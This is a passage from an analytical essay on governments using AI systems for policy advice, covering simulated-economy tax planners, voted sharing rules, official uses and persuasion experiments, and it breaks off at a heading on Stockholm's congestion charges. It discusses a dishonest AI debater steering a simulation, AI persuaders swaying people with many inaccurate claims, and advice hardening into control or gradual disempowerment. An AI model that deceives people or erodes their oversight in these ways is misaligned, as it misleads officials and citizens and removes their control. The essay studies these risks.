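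Nobody can look up what the city centre will be like in ten years, so the first system might run a simulation in which trade grows every year, and defend each year as plausible. If each good year has a 40 per cent chance and the years are independent, ten in a row have a chance of about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). Here the opponent could multiply the figures and show how unlikely the run is. In a realistic simulation, each year depends on the ones before, and nobody knows the true probabilities. In 2018, Irving and colleagues recognised that a dishonest debater can choose the random events so that every step looks reasonable but the final outcome is extremely unlikely, and they knew of no general solution. The opponent can answer with an equally plausible run in which the shops close. The official would then learn something useful, that the simulation cannot settle the matter, but he would still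 not know what will happen to the shops.

Whether the change is worth it for the city is a question about goals. The experiments offer no guidance on that, because they all scored judges against an answer that somebody already knew. AI systems can still debate values. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debates on subjective questions, with an AI model as judge, and found that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant role. That is to be expected in a debate about what a city should care about, though it would be a fault in one about traffic counts. If the closure adds five minutes to the journeys of 8,000 drivers and lets 3,000 people who live near the bridge sleep with their windows open, a driver and a resident could hear the same debate, believe every figure in it and reach opposite verdicts.

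## AI policy advice in use, and its effect on those who receive it

Researchers have already let AI systems design policies, including income taxes for a simulated economy and a rule for sharing money that players then voted on. Governments have been more cautious. Most of the uses they have announced involve drafting, and officials insist that people still make the decisions. That is less reassuring if those people tend to adopt whatever the system argues for, and experiments have begun to measure this.

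### Tax rates from a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy and let an AI system, the planner, set its income tax. Four or ten simulated workers moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for coins, with some earning more per house than others. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Each worker's score rose with money and fell with effort, while the planner's score measured social welfare. The planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares.

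Training was difficult because a tax that looks good while workers are still adjusting to it may look bad once they have. The researchers therefore exposed the workers to a wide range of random taxes before the planner began to learn.

They compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at a given income:

rate = (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

*G* is how much the government values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with one for the average person. The value of *a* is larger when few people earn much more than that income. The elasticity, *e*, measures how much people's earnings fall when tax takes a larger share. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, the formula gives a rate of 31 per cent when *e* is 0.87 and 12 per cent when *e* is 3.

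Those two elasticities come from the simulation, where the usual statistical method estimated 0.87 but the formula produced the highest welfare with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the planner raised the rate on the second-highest bracket, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The poorest workers earned too little to pay that rate, but they lost income because they sold those materials. Forrester distrusted intuition because of indirect effects like this one.

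With four workers, the planner's taxes beat the Saez formula by over 8 per cent on one measure of welfare and over 12 per cent on another, even though the researchers used the elasticity that worked best for the formula. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. In the four-worker case, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues wrote that it was "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the planner's schedules.

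They checked the method on a simpler economy where the Saez formula is known to be optimal, and the planner found nearly the same rates. This shows that the method can find a known optimum, but not that the simulated workers behave like people. A planner that compares billions of designs will also tend to select those whose benefits the simulation overstates (the optimizer's curse).

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports a test in which groups of four Americans recruited online played the building game for real money under four tax systems, including a hump-shaped schedule that the AI planner had discovered. The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula, and better than no tax, on the product of equality and total income. It did better than the other three systems on a measure that gives more weight to the poor.

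The researchers switched off trading in the human test because they could not make a usable interface for it. This removed the mechanism by which a tax on the richest worker had hurt the poorest. The test therefore gives some evidence that an odd tax schedule can work with real people, but none that the planner was right about this indirect effect. The researchers did not endorse the schedule for the real economy.

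Even with a perfect simulation, someone would still have had to choose the goal. Suppose one tax schedule yields 100 coins in total with an equality score of 0.5, and another yields 80 coins with a score of 0.7. If welfare is income multiplied by equality, the second schedule scores higher, 56 to 50. If a government cares less about equality and multiplies income by the square root of the equality score, the first scores higher, about 71 to 67. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the Saez tax always scored higher than a version of the US federal tax on one welfare measure and often scored lower on the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same criticism, and adds that the ranking assumes people can respond only in the ways the simulation allows. Real taxpayers can emigrate, for example, or hire an accountant.

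Later projects used language models as both planner and workers. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 simulated workers skills based on US census data, along with short biographies, such as one of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another copy of the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposed the tax rates. They claim higher welfare than the Saez formula in the abstract, but only similar welfare in the list of contributions. *TaxAgent* (2025), a similar project, reports more equality without much loss of output.

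Neither result shows how people would respond. A model playing an entrepreneur produces what its training text suggests an entrepreneur would say. In Karten and colleagues' experiments, the same model played both the planner and the citizens, so the planner would share the citizens' mistakes about how taxes affect work.

### A rule that players voted on

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. This meant that the researchers did not choose the goal themselves.

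Four players received coins in each round, and one of them usually received more than the others. Each chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players. The researchers compared the AI system's rule with three familiar ones. The table shows how each of these would divide the fund if the rich player put in 5 of her 10 coins and the three poor players each put in their 2 coins. The fund would then hold 11 × 1.6 = 17.6 coins.

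| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule had a weakness. Equal shares rewarded people who contributed nothing, so contributions fell over time. Paying players in proportion to the coins they contributed preserved the initial inequality. Under the third rule, rich players had little reason to contribute more, which left less to share.

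The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained simulated players to imitate how they played and voted. They then trained the AI system to win the simulated players' votes. Its rule resembled the third one, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI system's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again for money. The AI system's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment according to coins contributed, and 54.5 per cent against the third rule. In the most unequal groups it did not reliably beat the third rule. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of the 244 people who tried both the trained players' divisions and the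 AI system's rule, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI system's rule.

The system's rule depends heavily on how the simulated players behave. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. Its rule paid mainly the three poor players, who formed the majority. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share, and 57.2 per cent of people preferred the original rule. Like Forrester's critics, the voters had found a false assumption about how people behave, although it took them ten rounds.

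Players could judge the rule without understanding how the system had found it because they had tried both it and its rival within half an hour. Nobody can try two housing policies this way. The vote showed only which rule a majority preferred, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that following the majority's preference could harm a minority. They describe their method as a research tool and say it does not support "AI government". *Social Environment Design* (2024) points out that the AI Economist's planner, by contrast, had a fixed goal that participants did not vote on.

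Many of the same researchers then tried a harder game, and the resulting rule was hard to explain. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) let an AI system hand out units from a shared pool of 200. Players could keep what they received or return some of it, and any units they returned grew by 40 per cent. If the system gave everyone equal amounts, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. If it gave in proportion to what each player had returned, those who returned nothing received nothing more and were permanently excluded. The AI system learned to cut off people who kept everything, then tempt them back a few rounds later with a generous offer. Its players earned more in total than those under either simple rule.

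The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. A fraction of the pool goes out in equal shares, the rest goes out in proportion to what players returned, and the fraction depends on how full the pool is:

equal fraction = (units in pool ÷ 200)²²

The simple rule rewards contributors until the pool is nearly full, then shares equally. With 180 units in the pool, about 10 per cent goes out equally, and with 195 units about 57 per cent does. In a second experiment with people, the simple rule earned as much as the AI system's and divided the gains more equally. A retrained AI system later earned somewhat more than the simple rule, but again divided the gains less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

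Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because the researchers explained it to them, which they could not do for the AI system's rule. Either way, the simple rule gave people nearly all the benefit of the unexplained policy. It may not always be possible to find a simple rule that does this, and Zheng and colleagues offered no such summary of their tax schedules.

### Drafting, advising and deciding in governments

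When a government uses an AI system to draft, the system writes text for a policy that people have chosen. When the system advises, it suggests what to choose. When it decides, its output takes effect without a person's approval. Official statements often describe a project as drafting when it also includes some advice.

Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used a platform called AI-Quryltai, built on a database of more than 800,000 legal acts, to help write a bill on children's safety online. *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, a report by the national news agency Qazinform, quotes the deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory as saying that AI "does not determine the content of public policy". Deputies revised every proposal with lawyers and security experts, and the bill went to the government for review. But the deputy speaker said that the platform had also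 helped to develop the measures themselves, including a filter that hides unverified apps and games from children, which amounts to policy advice. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* also lists modelling the consequences of proposed laws among the platform's intended functions, which would bring it closer to Forrester's use of simulation.

Japan's Digital Agency began a trial in November of an app that drafts ministers' and officials' answers to questions in parliament. Jiji Press' *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* reports that the app runs on a platform available to about 180,000 government workers. It produces several drafts within minutes, based on past answers and debates, and one setting adjusts a draft to reflect "political judgment". UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for parliamentary responses*, which summarises a Japan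 Times report, adds that officials can edit the drafts and must approve them. A system that works from past answers is unlikely to propose a surprising policy. It could still influence policy, because an official short of time may choose among the drafts instead of thinking of another answer.

Ireland's rules are stricter. Hosford (2026) reported in August, in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, that government departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to use these tools to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists.

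In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) quotes the questions he asked them, such as what others had done and whether the government should think the exact opposite. His spokesman said he used them only for general analysis and preliminary assessments, and sent them no security-sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that AI has no political opinions of its own and only rephrases views from its training. She warned that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence.

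Asking a model whether to do the opposite helps offset its tendency to agree with its user, but also invites counterintuitive policy claims. Kristersson's account gives no sign that such an answer ever changed a policy.

Sweden's government has since restricted these tools for security reasons, not because it doubted their advice. On 26 October 2026, according to *Țara UE care le interzice angajaților de la stat să mai folosească* (2026), it blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers to protect confidential information. Staff can still use Microsoft's Copilot, and some can reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform. Mediafax's *Securitatea datelor* reports that the tax agency already had similar limits. Auditors at the transport administration had found staff using about ten AI services, often riskily, and were concerned about both what staff typed in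 and how they handled the answers.

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report on Australia's welfare system, after an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The firm had used an AI system in preparing the report, and anyone who looked up the references could have caught the error. The department that commissioned the report said that the recommendations still stood. If so, they did not depend on the invented references, and an official who accepted the recommendations because of the long list of sources had been misled.

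Albania came closest to announcing an AI system that makes decisions. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a virtual assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama legally responsible for the virtual minister. Choosing between bids under published criteria is also a narrower task than choosing a policy.

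No government in these cases adopted a counterintuitive policy because an AI system recommended it. Such a case would be hard to spot, since an official who gets an idea from a chatbot need not mention it. But for now, there is no record of successes or failures in practice to support or weaken the argument that governments should follow AI advice even when it looks wrong.

### Whether people follow AI advice

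Psychologists often measure reliance on advice by how far people move from their first answer toward the advice. If an official expects a road to cost 100 million, is advised that it will cost 140 million, and changes his estimate to 120 million, he has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

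Numerical estimates are an easy case, because few people are attached to a guess about a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested a task closer to an official's work. They gave participants, including Dutch civil servants, advice about a teacher that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so officials do not necessarily defer more to a machine's score than to a person's. In one experiment, participants followed negative advice more readily when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, but the civil servants did not show this pattern.

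Neither study let the adviser argue. A language model can reply to objections, and that appears to make a large difference.

### Persuasion by weight of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional charity canvassers.

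| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI systems' lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human persuader reliably did better than the AI systems.

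The AI systems were especially effective with people who disagreed at the start, as people usually do when they hear a counterintuitive claim. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. The AI systems' advantage was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. The participants were paid volunteers, and the systems had instructions to persuade them. An official who expects to be persuaded in this way may be harder to convince.

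The AI systems' advantage over the debaters came mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made an AI system write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slow version made about 12 factual claims per conversation and the normal one about 37. Across all groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

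Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a consistent result, after testing 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues and checking 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

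This could affect policy advice even if the developer intends no deception. If it trains its AI adviser by rewarding answers that officials find convincing, the adviser may make more claims, and a larger share of them may be false. An official can check one claim against its source in an afternoon, but checking all 37 from a single conversation would take him every afternoon for more than seven working weeks. He could reduce the problem by asking which three claims the advice most depends on and checking those.

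The 2026 experiments also tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

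This decay in the persuasive effect is reassuring for public opinion, unless people talk to such systems often. It is less reassuring for governments, because an official may sign a contract or order a demolition while still convinced. If a city waits several weeks between hearing the advice and voting on it, its council has time to check the main claims, and some of the persuasive effect can wear off.

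## How advice that cannot be checked could become control

One persuasive conversation with an AI system has little effect months later, but an office may use the same system every day for years. If officials get used to accepting its advice on matters they cannot check, the system could end up determining policy although no law gives it any power. Neither the system nor its developer would have to plan this. It could happen in five steps:

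1. The system is right on matters that officials can check.
2. They follow it on matters they cannot check.
3. Overruling it becomes hard to justify.
4. The skills and staff needed to judge it fade.
5. People still make the decision formally, but its content comes from the system.

The evidence is strong for the first step, partial for the second and mostly theoretical for the rest.

### From a good record to a formality

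AI systems often give good answers to questions that people can check by looking up the answer or waiting for it. By late 2025 their forecasts were not far behind those of the best human forecasters, and a computer can now check many of their mathematical proofs. Suppose an official and a system disagree on 50 questions that he can later check, such as next quarter's tax receipts, and the system is right on 45 of them. He should then give its forecasts of tax receipts more weight than his own.

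He would be wrong to expect the same success rate on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, when he will no longer be in office to see the results. Experiments show that people take advice from algorithms seriously and that AI systems can change their minds about policies. But no government is known to have adopted a surprising policy on such advice, so the claim that officials would do so is still a conjecture.

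*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a reason why advice that cannot be checked could become control. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A manager can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but she will let it stand if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate gains real authority when the manager is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A minister with too many files is in a similar position with an AI system, except that she may not know what its training has led it to favour. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and predicts that people will hand over decisions until making their own seems illogical, but this is a starting assumption of the paper, not a finding.

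An official who overrules a system with a good record has to explain himself if things go wrong, but he can blame the system if he followed it. Suppose a mistake damages his career three times as much if he overruled the advice as if he followed it. He will then overrule it only when he is more than 75 per cent sure it is mistaken, because at 75 per cent the expected damage is equal either way (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). If he is 70 per cent sure, he will follow advice he thinks is probably wrong.

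The threefold penalty is invented, and in reality following the advice could be penalized more than ignoring it. In 1969 a mayor who pulled down homes because a computer recommended it would probably have suffered more than one who ignored the computer. Forrester expected this to change, and wrote that ignoring the new methods would become a breach of public trust. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that competition will push companies to replace human managers with AI systems, because those that refuse will lose money immediately. A city council has fewer competitors than a company, so the pressure on it should be weaker.

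Checking advice also takes trained people, and their jobs become harder to justify as the advice improves. If a planning office received 200 proposals a year from an AI system and a planner needed two weeks to check each one, the work would take 400 weeks, or about nine planners. If one proposal in 100 contained a serious mistake, they would catch at most two mistakes a year, and a treasurer looking for savings may question whether all nine are needed. If she kept only two, they could check about 45 proposals a year and would catch a mistake roughly every other year, so the office would be less likely to notice if the system got worse.

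Economic theory supports this worry. In a model from *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a firm may refuse to delegate to an AI system that outperforms its staff, because delegating would weaken the staff's incentive to develop their own judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people will stop training for work they expect AI to take over, even before it does. These arguments about incentives do not measure how quickly planners or doctors lose their skills.

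An official in such an office may still sign everything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) observes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the formal right to approve. Suppose a city could do ten things about its traffic, and the system lists three ways of closing Mill Bridge, from the previous example. The official can choose freely among the three, but the list does not include leaving the bridge open and retiming the traffic lights. Civil servants limited ministers' choices in this way long before computers, so explaining it requires no new theory of AI.

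*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper about research laboratories, gives a test for whether approval is real. The approver must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. An official without planners can read the evidence but has nobody to ask for further checks.

Citizens could lose control in this way without suffering any harm, and they might be prosperous and well governed throughout. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. When advice becomes control, the result is disenfranchisement.

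### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The legal scholar John Danaher described a version of this danger in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), before chatbots were in common use. He uses "algocracy", a word he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, for government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation in decisions. He does not mean machines that seize power, and he thinks such systems can have many good qualities.

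He argues that a legitimate public procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. Modeling his argument on David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, he reasons that if it is wrong to give power to wise people whose reasons others cannot assess, it is wrong to give it to algorithms for the same reason.

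Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses as an example. The software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products end up side by side. This wastes less space than sorting them by type, but workers cannot find anything unless the software plots a route for them. The example is good evidence that people can come to depend on a system they cannot follow. It is weaker evidence that they lose control, because workers can see whether an item is on the shelf and managers can count the orders. Officials cannot check the effects of a housing policy that quickly.

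Danaher argues that keeping a person involved does not solve the problem. A tax agency could have an algorithm pick people to audit only when an official asks, or have it continuously send recommendations for officials to approve or override. Either way, if the algorithm relies on factors too complex for people to interpret, officials will struggle to judge its choices. Danaher adds that agencies cannot simply insist on understandable systems because secrecy laws protect many algorithms, systems that learn their own rules often cannot explain them, and each new algorithm works on top of many others.

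Danaher rejects resisting such systems altogether, mainly because people would lose their benefits. Algorithms help electricity grids make better use of renewable energy and can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss. The law professor Tal Zarsky argues that they can also protect minorities from the prejudices of human officials. Danaher accepts this argument only in part, since programmers can build their own prejudices into the rules.

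He then considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people participate:

- **Human review.** A 1995 European directive gave people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. But if only specialists can understand the system, review hands power to the specialists, and the result is an epistocracy.
- **Improving human minds** with drugs or implants. This might help ordinary people keep up with experts, but not with a system that sorts through billions of pieces of data.
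- **Recording officials' conduct**, so that citizens can watch the authorities as the authorities watch them. The recordings would not explain why an algorithm chose someone.
- **A personal AI assistant for everyone.** Most people would depend on others to build it. In chess, the best partners for a computer were not the best players, who were too inclined to overrule it.

Danaher concludes that combining review with human enhancement has the best chance of working, but that it may come too late. Language models have since made the personal assistant much more useful than he expected, because anyone can ask one to explain a regulation in plain language. But tests of models' written reasoning have shown that the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. The chess example now supports him more strongly, because programs have become so good that a human partner adds little.

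### States that need their citizens less

Danaher is concerned with whether people can understand public decisions, while Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments serve their citizens at all. They define disempowerment as being unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and argue that it could happen gradually, without any AI system trying to seize power.

On their account, people influence large institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People overlook this second kind of influence because they have never lived without it. In the United States, for example, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI systems did most of the work, the state would have less reason to educate its people or keep them content.

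Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year in revenue, 60 billion of it from workers. If half of them stop work for a year in protest, the government loses 30 billion. If AI companies instead supply 90 billion and workers 10 billion, the same protest costs the government 5 billion.

AI advice speeds up this process. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Elections would continue, but any review of the systems' work would probably depend on other AI systems. They also think institutions would not reliably correct one another, because a wealthy industry can influence both laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, which would depend less on them. *Gradual disempowerment shell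 games and flinches*, a follow-up post, argues more generally that each remedy sounds reasonable until one asks what protects the institution that has to carry it out.

The best historical support for Kulveit and colleagues' argument comes from states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to the people they do not need to tax. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state does not automatically stop serving its citizens when it needs less of their money. Norway still needs citizens to run its ministries and army, though, while the argument concerns a state that would not need them even for that. Nobody has observed such a state, so the argument extrapolates from partial cases.

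*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, contends that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work does not reflect their members' values, important work could drift away from what people want. The paper does not claim that its data show this.

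In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what its instructions require. A housing ministry's system might meet every target for new homes, for instance, while nobody asks whether people still want the targets. This argument answers a possible objection that an AI system which does what officials want should help them keep control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical post, credits the paper with showing how competition adds to two more familiar dangers, AI systems with bad goals and a few people taking power.

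In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in this account runs in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but say little about people fighting back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently because their laws and institutions differ.

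He is right that a story without organised opposition is incomplete. The people of Lowell who protested against slum clearance did not need to understand a model to know that they might lose their homes. But citizens cannot easily tell when a ministry's software has left an option off a shortlist, so resistance is likely to be weakest where decisions change without visible losers. As for differences between countries, Kulveit and colleagues fear that a country which gave up the benefits of AI would fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be those where people had the least influence.

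### Limits on the modellers of 1969

Forrester had to persuade politicians of one claim at a time. His lectures to officials took hours, and Moynihan, who welcomed the argument in Washington, had his own reasons for doing so. An AI adviser also has no effect until somebody acts on its advice. On a large and visible policy such as demolishing homes, it would be as constrained as Forrester was, because a council would have to vote and tenants would object. It would be much less constrained on small matters, because once an office has installed a system, it can contribute to hundreds of drafts and shortlists a year without anyone deciding each time whether to trust it.

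Rival experts also limited Forrester's influence. James Hester tested his conclusions at the same university, and HUD's committee rejected them. These critics had learned their subjects without his model and did not depend on it for their jobs. An AI adviser will face such critics only as long as cities and universities keep employing people who can work without it. If the critics consult the same few AI systems, their objections will come partly from the source they are supposed to check.

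Forrester's group was also small. It applied the urban model in Lowell and taught a simpler version of the method in Concord, so a mistake could have harmed only a few places, and people could have detected it by comparing them with others. An AI system can advise every city in a country at once, which would leave few unadvised cities for comparison.

Forrester worked on only a few subjects, so officials who doubted him about cities lost nothing by ignoring him. That limit on his influence would hardly apply to an AI adviser that also writes an official's letters, summarises his reports and answers his legal questions. The official would find it much harder to do without the system, even if he distrusted its advice on housing.

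### The cost of refusing good advice

The most serious objection to this caution is that it could kill people. Suppose a health agency receives 100 recommendations from an AI system. Following each of the 90 correct ones saves 10 lives, and following each of the 10 wrong ones causes 20 deaths. Staff who check the recommendations would stop 8 of the 10 wrong ones but also reject 5 correct ones by mistake.

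| What the agency does | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Net lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows everything | 90 | 10 | 700 |
| Checks first | 85 | 2 | 810 |

On these figures, blind trust saves 700 more lives than refusing everything, which is a conclusive argument against refusing everything. The gain from checking is much smaller and disappears if the staff do it badly. If they stop only 2 of the 10 bad recommendations and reject 15 good ones, the agency saves 590 lives (75 × 10 − 8 × 20), fewer than the 700 it would save by trusting every recommendation.

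If an update made the system worse, so that only 60 of its recommendations were right, following all of them would lose 200 more lives than it saved (60 × 10 − 40 × 20 = −200). An agency that had dismissed its staff might not discover this for years. Keeping the staff is therefore partly insurance, and how much to spend on it depends on how likely the system is to get worse and how quickly anyone else would notice. For advice that produces results within weeks, the agency could rely mostly on those results to judge the system.

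Danaher would add that a decision's legitimacy depends on more than saving lives. This is harder to defend when actual lives are at stake. A patient's family might accept a somewhat worse decision from a procedure they could understand, but probably not if it meant hundreds more deaths. His argument is stronger where the outcomes are close or where people disagree about which outcome is better.

### Experts whom nobody can check already

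People already obey rules they could not work out for themselves, such as a building code that requires beams of a certain thickness. Danaher admits this and answers that dependence on experts is a compromise, which people should give up if they can. That does not show that depending on an AI system is any worse. His better answer is that new technology may widen the gap between those who control the data and those who live with the results.

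Relying on engineers is tolerable because there are many of them, trained in different places, and a court can call one to testify against another. An engineer can also lose her licence if a building collapses. If human planners can still dispute an AI adviser's advice and someone answers for its failures, then it is one more expert and the objection succeeds. But if it has replaced the planners, citizens depend on it more than they ever depended on any single engineer. The objection is therefore only as strong as the evidence that planners will keep their skills, and neither side has evidence on that question.

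### Rival AI systems

Competition might restrain AI systems as it does engineers. In court, each side's lawyer presents selective evidence, but the loser can appeal. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole on how such rivalry keeps one-sided advocates in check.

More surprisingly, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that a person who consults several AI systems, each with somewhat wrong goals, can do about as well as with one that shares her goals exactly. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the systems' goals comes close to her own. Suppose an official cares equally about jobs and housing, while one system favours only jobs and the other only housing. An equal mixture of the two matches her goals. The condition is easier to meet when the available systems are more varied.

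If both systems also favour policies that make cities buy more AI services, every mixture of the two has the same bias, and the condition fails if that bias is strong enough. Competition over goals also does not remove the systems' shared false beliefs, which Kim and colleagues found to be most common among the more accurate models.

The paper also considers a user who tries out the systems for a while and then picks the best one. If some mixture of their goals comes close to hers, competition to be chosen leads to a nearly ideal result for her. She can judge advice on bus timetables this way, because she can see within months which system served her best, but she can't try out advice on a policy that takes 20 years to work before choosing. Competition between AI systems therefore protects people best on matters they could have checked anyway, though it would still expose some mistakes on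 others.

### Whether a veto is enough

Forrester's critics could take comfort that Lowell's council left slum housing standing despite what his model implied. The right to reject advice is a real protection when doing nothing is safe. If an official rejects advice to close Mill Bridge, traffic continues as before. But a government that rejects a draft budget still needs a budget, and doing nothing in an epidemic is dangerous. In such cases, an official can refuse the advice only if someone is able to write an alternative.

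An official with a veto also needs time to judge the advice. If he receives 40 recommendations a day and has six hours to consider them, he can give each one nine minutes. If he vetoed only the few that looked strange, he would block bad surprising advice and some good surprising advice, but he would approve harmful recommendations that looked ordinary.

A veto can also remain in law after its holder has stopped using it. Every bill that the British Parliament passes still needs the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. Monarchs lost this power in practice to a Parliament that voters later came to control, after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and not because their advisers were well informed. The case shows that a formal right can lose its practical force, but gives little support to the idea that this happens quietly.

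When people stop using a power, their ability to recover it matters more than whether they still formally hold it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A council that has approved whatever its AI system proposed for ten years could still change course if it can hire planners who know how to work without the system. If there are none left to hire, the council can veto the system's policies but cannot replace them with its own.

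## Acting on surprising advice while citizens keep the decision

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers who entered or left the inner city. Transport economists had recommended such charges for decades, but a common objection is that they will not work, and just before the start two-thirds of residents with an opinion said they would vote against them. The city tried the charges for seven months, measured the results, switched them off and then held a referendum, where 53 per cent of valid votes were in favour. Experts supplied the idea and the forecasts, and voters decided whether to keep the charges.

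### Seven months of charges

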